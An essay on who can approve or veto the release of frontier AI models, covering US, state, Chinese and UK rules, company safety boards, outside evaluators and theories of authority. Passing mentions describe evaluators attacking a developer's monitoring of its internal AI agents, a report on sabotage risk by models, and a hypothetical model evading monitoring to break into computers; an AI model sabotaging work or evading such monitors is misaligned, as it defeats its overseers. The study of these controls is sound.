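The Center for American Progress, which considers the framework voluntary in name only, objects that Congress never authorised such a system. It worries that an administration could use the system to favour its allies. For example, an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or block one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that outsiders cannot tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one.

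The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes formal licensing but considers the present arrangement worse. An agency like the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, tied to specific risks and within limits set by Congress. It has to give public reasons, and companies can appeal. Cato argues that under the White House's process, nobody knows what made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough. In June, Cato analyst Juan Londoño told PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction", but he already worried about how vaguely it defined the models subject to scrutiny.

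Cato also concludes from the Fable affair that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will likely face retaliation. The affair is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic says the government tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. It better supports the worry that a developer can cooperate with testing and still have its model blocked afterwards.

Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes the boldest legal claim, that the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". How much this matters depends on whether taking part is really optional, because officials need little legal authority to invite a company to share a model but much more to punish one that declines.

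Developers can face pressure to take part even without threats. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy points out that because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. A company that stays away also gives up the commercial advantage of helping to choose the trusted partners. The framework could become irrelevant if developers ignored it, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

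The administration's case begins with the text of the order, which does not require developers to submit a model or penalize them for refusing. When Trump signed it, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", explaining that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the aim as protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the country's lead in AI. Early access serves that aim by letting hospitals, banks and utilities use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get it.

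Many in the industry welcomed this approach. The head of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, praised the order as voluntary and phased, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Anthropic called it an important step. OpenAI wanted the government to make testing mandatory for the most powerful models, which suggests that it did not object to all government review. But these reactions date from early June, before the export controls showed what the government might do to a developer that disagreed with it.

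The critics and the administration can both be right, because the critics are mostly describing the government's power over developers, while the administration is describing whether its requests are legally binding. A developer that ignores a request under the framework breaks no licensing rule, unless it has signed an agreement to comply. But it knows what export controls did to Fable 5. The withheld records give the critics some support, since the government describes them as identifying partners "cleared" for early access. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete. The records show officials approving who could have a model early, not whether the public could have it.

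A better test would come if a developer publicly declined to take part and released a covered model anyway. If the government did nothing, the framework would look voluntary. If it responded with export controls without new evidence of danger, the critics' description would be hard to deny.

By December the administration had added further commitments but no formal power to block a release. In late September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

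Jay Clayton, who leads a federal task force on AI, has said that the government is considering mandatory incident reporting but doesn't want to hold developers back (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to go further and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills on the subject were still pending on 1 December.

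### California and New York

New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury noted when Trump signed the federal order. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that honestly reports a worrying test result and releases the model anyway has met its duty to disclose.

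New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works much like California's law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Even under the original version, developers would have made the first judgement of risk themselves and would not have needed the state's approval to deploy.

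### China and the United Kingdom

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company offering the mainland public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures call this filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, so it works much like a licence. The test is partly political, since the measures prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state as well as harms such as discrimination. Authorities can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend the service in serious cases. The measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the regulator's approval concerns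 public services more than dangerous capabilities.

The United Kingdom had no general power to approve or block frontier models as of September 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and can report a danger, but it can't forbid a release. Other regulators can act within their own fields. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that seriously breaches the Online Safety Act, and the data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. An official who thought a model was too good at hacking would have to persuade its developer not to release it, or find a breach of an existing law.

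### The powers compared

| Jurisdiction and rule | Who decides | Test | Stage | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Once the model is on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (main duties not yet in effect) | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | The Act's requirements for the intended use | Before sale | No lawful sale, and fines |
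| US, export controls | Commerce Department | For the rule used against Fable 5, unacceptable risk of military intelligence use | Before or after release, for foreign access | Civil or criminal penalties |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | NSA director decides which models are covered, with no formal power to block them | Classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None in the order |
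| California, SB 53 | No approver; attorney general enforces | Disclosure and reporting duties | At release and after incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No approver; attorney general enforces | Disclosure and reporting duties | At release and after incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security and content rules | Before public launch | Correction orders or suspension of the service |
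| UK | No general approver | None for frontier models as such | Testing by agreement | None for declining a test |

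## Review boards, auditors and safety-case approvers

A developer may also need approval from bodies with no public licensing power, such as a committee of its own board or an outside testing firm. Their power to bind a developer who disagrees depends largely on who can overrule or dissolve these bodies.

If a statute requires a body's agreement, the developer can't remove the requirement. A requirement in a contract is easier to remove. Suppose Larkfield promises a chain of hospitals that it will supply only models that a named testing firm has passed. Larkfield can't overrule the firm alone, but it can drop the clause if the hospitals agree. If it breaks the contract, a court may award the hospitals money without stopping Larkfield from selling the model to anyone else. A corporate charter can give a committee or trust power over the company, usually until shareholders with enough votes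 amend it. If a body's power rests only on the developer's promise, the developer can end that power by withdrawing the promise.

### Research ethics boards

Universities and hospitals have long had boards that can stop their research. In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule require an institutional review board to approve most human-subjects research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. The board must have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members can't review projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

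Suppose a university researcher wants to test whether a chatbot helps people with depression. Under 45 CFR 46.109, the university's institutional review board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond, in person or in writing. The section doesn't create an appeal to a higher body, so the researcher has to persuade the same board.

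Under Section 46.112, the university's own officials may not approve a study that the board rejected. They may still block one that the board approved, perhaps because the university can't afford to insure it.

This one-way veto makes sense if approving a harmful study is worse than rejecting a good one. Suppose the board misses 10% of harmful studies and the officials, judging independently, miss 20%. Only 2% of harmful studies would get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of good studies, almost 10% of good studies would never start. In practice the gain in safety is smaller, because both read the same application and are likely to miss some of the same problems.

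The rule also makes sense given people's incentives. A university gains grants and prestige from a study while the participants bear most of the physical risk, so its officials have more reason to overrule a refusal than an approval. Executives about to launch an expensive model face a similar temptation. The weakness of the veto is that it doesn't account for the harm delay can cause. A rejected trial may have led to a treatment, and the patients who would have benefited are not represented on the board, much as the security teams that wanted Fable 5 had no part in the decision to restrict it.

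An institution can also look for a more lenient board. Section 46.112 requires approval by "an" institutional review board, and many institutions use commercial boards instead of running their own. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, submitted a fake study of an invented surgical product to three boards, and one of them approved it after the other two rejected it. A veto that is final within one institution therefore might not stop a project whose sponsor can try elsewhere. A frontier developer that could choose among several private approvers would have the same option, unless the rules made one approver's refusal count with the others.

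The existing boards can't do much about dangerous models. Under Section 46.111, they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board could protect the people who talk to the depression chatbot, but it couldn't reject the study on the grounds that someone might later use the underlying model for cyberattacks.

### Safety boards inside AI companies

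OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having an ethics board's veto. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published terms that placed the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under those terms, the committee can halt a release even if it is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI could not dissolve the committee without breaking terms that a public official had relied on.

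Most decisions are made without the committee using its veto. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides, though the board can reverse the decision. In an interview with the Associated Press in late 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has never objected or whether management changes its plans whenever the committee objects.

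OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be for a board to use its formal powers against people with money and allies. In November 2023, the board fired Altman as chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity, and that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The dispute was about confidence in Altman rather than a particular model, but directors considering a veto of a profitable release could reasonably expect similar pressure.

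Anthropic's founders created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to try to protect the company's board from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh shareholders' profits against a public mission, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect directors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangements to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company.

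The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's 2026 share prospectus. If the trustees thought a model about to be released was too dangerous, the charter would let them try to persuade the directors, or replace them and rely on the new directors to act in time.

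Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, gives the Trust a more direct way to intervene. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the February 2026 version as giving senior officers, the board and the Trust "veto points" on big advances in capability. But thezvi also stresses that the company can change the policy at any time. The power to object to a particular advance is therefore less secure than the Trust's power over directors, though more useful, because the power over directors is in the charter and hard to remove.

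The Trust could also lose its power. Under the original 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The 2026 filing allows for the possibility that the Class T shares will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. For now the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors would struggle to weaken the Trust against the founders' wishes. The trustees have less protection from the founders, whom they would most likely have to overrule.

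Anthropic's announced restraint came from management. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei said the company would add six weeks of safety work to each new model's development until January, and then consider an extension. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that Amodei did not attribute the decision to an incident at the company. Six weeks is a significant delay when the leading American developers are often only months apart. But the decision shows only that Anthropic's executives will slow down when they think they should, and the Trust exists for cases in which they see no need to.

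At Google DeepMind, the reviewers are the company's own governance bodies. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, can be released externally only after an internal review finds its safety case adequate. An earlier version named councils of company staff as possible reviewers. Google doesn't routinely publish these bodies' refusals, and they have little protection because the company can reorganise or abolish them at will. In 2019 it dissolved an outside AI ethics council, which had only an advisory role, little more than a week after announcing it, when employees protested against one of the members.

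### What a safety-case approver decides

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose Larkfield wants to sell a model to the public and has to show that the model won't give amateurs serious help with biological weapons. Larkfield would state that claim precisely and describe the model, its users and its safeguards. It might use test results to argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that the model has the knowledge but the safeguards keep users from getting it. A good safety case also specifies what would invalidate it, such as a new jailbreak or a decision to let users retrain the model.

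Under a safety-case system the developer carries the burden of proof, so a gap in the evidence counts against release, and the approver can reject the case without showing that the model is dangerous. It may find that Larkfield's testers were too inexperienced to stand in for real attackers, or that they tested an earlier version of the model. It may also accept every test result and still conclude that the remaining risk is too high.

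The burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose the approver will accept a model only if fewer than one in 1,000 serious attempts to misuse it succeed, and Larkfield's testers fail in all 300 of their attempts. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, they show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. Larkfield would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate was below 0.1%. Larkfield therefore can't release the model yet if it has to prove the model safe, but the same 300 attempts would give the approver no evidence if it had to prove the model dangerous.

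British nuclear regulation has worked this way for decades. Nobody may build or run a nuclear power station in Great Britain without a site licence from the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence alone does not allow the operator to start the reactor. ONR uses the licence's 36 standard conditions to set hold points, which are stages, such as loading the fuel, that the operator can't pass without ONR's consent. The operator submits a safety case for each stage, and ONR's specialists may ask for more analysis or withhold consent. ONR can also order an operator to shut down a running plant.

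The operator must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret this to mean that it must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator prosecuted for failing in this duty has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. ONR also publishes targets for the yearly risk that accidents at a site will kill any particular person nearby. It expects operators to keep this risk below one in 10,000 and sets an objective of one in a million. Between those levels, the operator has to justify every precaution it leaves out.

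Competent reviewers can still disagree. Suppose a backup pump would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million. One reviewer may consider the cost grossly disproportionate while another does not, because the law sets no fixed ratio. Agencies can disagree too. British regulators accepted the French-designed EPR reactor after its designers added a backup control system that does not rely on computers. The French regulator did not require such a system for the EPR at Flamanville. The two agencies had comparable expertise and assessed much the same design, but wanted different degrees of protection against a software failure.

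People who approve AI safety cases have less evidence to work with than their nuclear counterparts. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and a reactor's physics doesn't change once it is in use. A model's users may find a way around its safeguards within days, as the Fable 5 affair showed, so its safety case can become outdated much faster. This is a reason to require the developer to update the case after release. Having less evidence also gives honest reviewers much more room to disagree.

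Such a disagreement arose over Anthropic in November 2026. One threshold in the company's scaling policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for months and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR thought AI itself probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

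In the 9 November system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors it had determined that the threshold had been met, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the first assessment concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

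METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to prove whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic could therefore have defended either answer under a policy that left the question to its own judgement. It chose the more cautious answer for the company as a whole, which counts in its favour, but an outside approver could have insisted on that answer earlier if the burden of proof had been on the developer.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

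An auditor reports what it finds, and someone else usually decides what to do about it. Such reporting is fairly new for frontier models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR acknowledging that its early work with developers consisted of informal pilots without formal commitments on access. METR, then called ARC Evals, also said of its work on GPT-4 that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version.

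Access has since improved greatly. For a review in October 2025, METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a draft critique by the company's staff, and interviews with key employees. METR could dispute Anthropic's argument but had no power to reject it. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and later joined a similar exercise at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

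In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. Evaluators who work inside a developer like this are called embedded evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute them. The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish, so Anthropic could keep an unfavourable finding private.

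Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks to detect risks early, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits METR's access but not its power. A bank can't choose its supervisor or end the inspection, and the supervisor can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Anthropic, by contrast, selected METR, set the limits of its access, and has not given it power to stop a release.

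The choice of evaluator also affects independence. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic will pay its other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that an open letter from a group of evaluators had opposed this kind of commercial tie. A firm that earns much more from selling Claude than from evaluating it has an obvious reason to be lenient, even if its staff are honest.

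METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows what an independent evaluator can and can't do. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers who can't see it can't judge which motive mattered more.

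That arrangement did not require Anthropic to stop work when METR reported the acceleration. The company's announcement about the threshold came five days later, and its six-week delays followed within the month. The report may have contributed to both, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so it is hard to say how much difference the report made.

### The White House accord and adverse audits

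President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026 in which all six companies promised outside auditing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

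The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could therefore hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have an external auditor. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might reduce such differences, but they would then be setting the standards for their own audits.

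The 31 December deadline for hiring auditors was firmer than the companies' commitment on board oversight. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could deliver its first findings before the committee that is supposed to act on them has met.

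Suppose Larkfield signs the accord and its auditor reports in February that the monitoring system misses half of the model's attempts to break into other computers. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any issues. None of the four layers gives the auditor power to stop the model or requires Larkfield to take it offline during the repairs. If the directors think the auditor is wrong, they can keep selling the model. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the signatories suggested it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

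Earlier promises give some reason for doubt. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, including one to test models internally and externally. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said yes, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Silence doesn't prove that a company abandoned its pledge, and several had reported progress. But the election left it unclear which companies still considered themselves bound.

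An adverse financial audit has force because public rules attach consequences to it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept annual accounts on which the auditor has given an adverse opinion, so a listed company can't note its disagreement and carry on. The auditor can't punish anyone, but the company needs its approval. A law could treat AI audits the same way by making a favourable report a condition of release. Some pending US bills would have the government license private bodies to verify models. A law that only requires a company to commission an audit would leave the company free to release a model that failed.

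Even without such a law, an adverse audit can lead customers to cancel contracts, and a regulator that already has power over the model may use the findings as evidence. A company that publicly claims to have passed an audit it failed may also be liable for deceiving consumers or investors. That liability does not apply if the company publishes the bad result and releases the model anyway.

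## Whose judgement of the risk is more reliable

Larkfield's directors can ignore an auditor they think is wrong, but they would have to obey a licensing agency. One defence of this power is that the agency would judge the danger better than a company with a product to sell. Developers reply that they built the model and know it better than any official could.

### Raz's argument from better judgement

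Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is the best-known attempt to base authority on better judgement. Raz thought an authority should serve the people it directs by helping them do what they already have reason to do. He called this the service conception and built it from three theses.

Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taxation. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a tax law gives them an efficient and fair way to do it. Larkfield likewise has reason not to give criminals a tool for attacking hospitals, and reason to give hospitals a tool for defending themselves. An agency that weighs these reasons decides on the right grounds, even if it weighs them badly, but one that blocks the model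 to protect a state-owned competitor does not. The reasons that apply to Larkfield include moral ones, so it can't object that the order doesn't benefit its shareholders.

The account centers on the normal justification thesis, which Adams's argument relied on. Under this thesis, the agency has authority over Larkfield if Larkfield would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to it by treating the agency's orders as binding than by judging for itself. The agency may therefore seem to lack authority over a developer that knows its model better than the agency does. Larkfield's engineers chose the training data and have tested the model for months, while the agency's staff have perhaps had it for 30 days.

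Knowing more about the model doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. Raz mentioned bias and weak resolve, as well as ignorance, among the reasons someone else might judge better than he would. Larkfield's engineers may understand the model perfectly and still talk themselves into a launch that will earn them bonuses. They may also lack facts that the agency can learn from other parts of government, such as what a hostile intelligence service is planning.

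Raz accepted that authority of this kind extends only to the people who would do better by following it, and only on the subjects where they would. The agency might therefore have authority over Larkfield on whether foreign spies would want the model, but not on whether a particular classifier will resist jailbreaks. It might have authority on both questions over a start-up with no security testers. This is awkward for a regulator because almost every developer will consider itself an expert.

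Coordination gives the agency a stronger claim to authority over the experts. Raz considered the ability to coordinate people a major source of legitimate authority, perhaps the main one. Larkfield may be willing to spend another two months on testing only if its competitors do the same. The agency can make them all wait by ordering them to, which Larkfield can't do however well it understands its own model. An order to one company, like the letter about Fable 5, doesn't have this advantage.

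Raz argued that a legitimate order replaces a subject's own reasons. He called this the pre-emption thesis and compared it to arbitration. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to act on her ruling, and the loser can't then count his original arguments again, because she has already weighed them. Likewise, Larkfield may still believe that the agency overestimated the risk of cyberattacks, but it may not treat that belief as a reason to release the model.

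Critics such as the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a case. Raz replied that people can make an exception for clear mistakes without reopening every decision. A clear mistake need not be large. In a long sum, a whole-number answer is clearly wrong if exactly one of the figures has a decimal fraction, though the error may be tiny, while an error of thousands may go unnoticed until someone redoes the addition. If the agency tested last year's model by mistake, Larkfield can see the error without repeating the assessment. If the agency put the chance of a serious attack at 2% and Larkfield puts it at 0.5%, any error by the agency may be more serious, but Larkfield can establish it only by repeating the assessment.

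*The Problem of Authority*, Raz's restatement twenty years later, modified the account and defended it against critics. It paired the normal justification thesis with the independence condition, under which an authority can bind people only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Government psychologists might choose better friends for someone than he would, but he should still choose his own. This condition does little to help Larkfield, because although its engineers may have a personal stake in deciding what sort of work to do, whether a product endangers millions of strangers is hardly a private matter.

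Raz also thought people must be able to know that an authority meets these conditions, because otherwise they can't reliably benefit from following it. This requirement is more useful to a developer. If the agency's tests and past results are secret, as they are under the White House framework, Larkfield has little basis for believing that it would do better by obeying, even if the agency's record is excellent.

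### Better judgement and the right to command

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that judging better than someone doesn't give you a right to command them. He imagines a client who would earn more by following her financial adviser's instructions than by choosing her own investments. She would be wise to follow the adviser's instructions, but she wrongs nobody if she doesn't, and the adviser has no standing to demand an explanation. Darwall thinks authority involves this standing to make demands and hold people to account.

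The same objection can be made about AI. Suppose METR predicts dangerous behaviour in Larkfield's models more accurately than Larkfield does. Larkfield would be foolish to ignore METR's warnings, but it seems odd to say that METR's accuracy gives it the authority to order Larkfield to cancel a launch. It would be odder still if Larkfield's main competitor gained authority over Larkfield's products because it employed the best forecasters.

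Raz answered that people can have a duty to follow someone's directives without owing it to that person, and without anyone having a right to demand compliance. On his view, a duty is a reason that applies to people whatever they want and that displaces competing reasons. Defenders of Raz can also say that the adviser merely makes recommendations to people who want to get richer, and that people are free not to want this. That reply works for investments, but Larkfield isn't free to be indifferent to whether its model helps someone start an epidemic. The more urgent the danger, the harder it is for Raz to explain why an accurate evaluator, or an accurate competitor, doesn't have authority over Larkfield.

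In a more extreme case from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, the Nazis ask George, who hates them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. By following their instructions, he does more to slow weapons production than he could by refusing, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. N. P. Adams would avoid this result by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to accept responsibility for its power to change what other people have to do.

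Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that a real authority's orders replace the subject's own reasons, but denies that helping the subject comply better with those reasons can make someone an authority. He seems to be right about the agency's standing to give orders. The agency's accuracy can explain why Larkfield should defer to it, but not why it may issue the order when an equally accurate nonprofit may not. Something else has to give the agency that standing, such as a democratic decision to appoint it. Accuracy would still matter after the appointment, because an agency that regularly made worse decisions than the companies it supervised would be hard to justify on any theory.

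### A worked example

A party can be right in most disagreements and still be the wrong one to have the final say. The numbers that follow are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 100 frontier models are ready for release and 10 of them are dangerous. Deciding alone, the developer would release 3 of the dangerous models and withhold 2 of the safe ones. The regulator would allow 1 dangerous model and block 12 safe ones. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and D the harm from keeping a safe one off the market.

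The total loss from the developer's mistakes is 3H + 2D, and the total from the regulator's is H + 12D, so the regulator does better when H is greater than 5D. If all mistakes were equally bad, the developer would do better, because it makes 5 mistakes and the regulator makes 13.

A block is disputed when the developer would have released the model. If the regulator and the developer make their errors independently, the regulator will on average block 90% of the 3 dangerous models that the developer would release, or 2.7. It will also block 12 safe models, of which the developer would have released about 11.7. The developer is therefore right in 11.7 of 14.4 disputed blocks, or about 81%.

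A developer with this record could correctly say that the regulator is usually wrong when they disagree. But if the developer could override the regulator, it would release 2.7 dangerous models along with 11.7 safe ones. That makes things worse when H exceeds about 4.3D. The developer can't avoid this by overriding only the mistaken blocks, because it believes all 14.4 are mistaken.

| Who decides | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld | Total cost if H = 3D | Total cost if H = 10D |
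|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone, or developer with a power to override | 3 | 2 | 11D | 32D |
| Regulator alone | 1 | 12 | 15D | 22D |
| Release only if both agree | 0.3 | 13.7 | 14.6D | 16.7D |

The threshold falls from 5D to 4.3D because a developer under a binding veto can still hold back a dangerous model that the regulator wrongly approved.

The same figures also apply to a developer that finds the regulator too lax. On average, the regulator will approve about 2.4 models that the developer would withhold, and only 0.7 of them will be dangerous, so the developer's doubts will be wrong about 71% of the time. The developer should still withhold these models if H exceeds about 2.5D, because that would prevent 0.7 dangerous releases while holding back 1.7 safe models.

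In practice, the two sides will probably share some errors. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the developer also misses the dangerous model that the regulator misses, and the 2 safe models the developer withholds are among the 12 that the regulator blocks. The disputed blocks then consist of 2 dangerous models and 10 safe ones, so the developer is right 83% of the time, and overriding is worse only when H exceeds 5D. If the errors never overlap, 3 dangerous models and 12 safe ones are in dispute, the developer is right 80% of the time, and the threshold is 4D. If the overlap differs between dangerous and safe models, the threshold can be anywhere from about 3.3D to 6D.

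Shared evidence does more damage if it makes the regulator less accurate. Suppose the regulator relies on the developer's test results and so misses the same 3 dangerous models as the developer, while still blocking 12 safe ones. Every disputed block would then be a mistake, so the veto would prevent no harm and the public would lose useful products.

The proportion of dangerous models makes an even larger difference. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous and both sides kept their original, independent error rates, the developer would be right in about 98% of disputed blocks. Letting the developer override those blocks would be worse than enforcing them only if H exceeded about 48D. That might well be true of a model that could help cause a pandemic, but probably not of one that would help thieves write slightly better phishing emails. D is also much smaller for a six-week delay than for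 a permanent ban.

A developer could reasonably ask for a limited right to override the regulator, for use only when it is especially confident. Suppose it were that confident about half of the safe models in dispute and a tenth of the dangerous ones. With 10 dangerous models in 100 and independent errors, these overrides would be worthwhile unless H exceeded about 22D. This is a good argument for letting someone else check the developer's evidence on appeal, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide when it is confident enough, since it would have a commercial reason to feel confident often.

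Better testing could help both sides estimate their error rates. But the ratio of H to D depends on values, and neither the developer's engineers nor the regulator's have special expertise in setting it.

### When several developers could release the same danger

Competing developers often reach similar capabilities within months of each other, and a single release may be enough to expose everyone to the danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects all the others. They found that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, even if everyone cares only about the common good. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

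Suppose 5 developers can each release a model with the same dangerous capability, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging the danger acceptable. The probability that all 5 judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the probability that at least one releases its model is about 0.41, even though each developer is 90% reliable.

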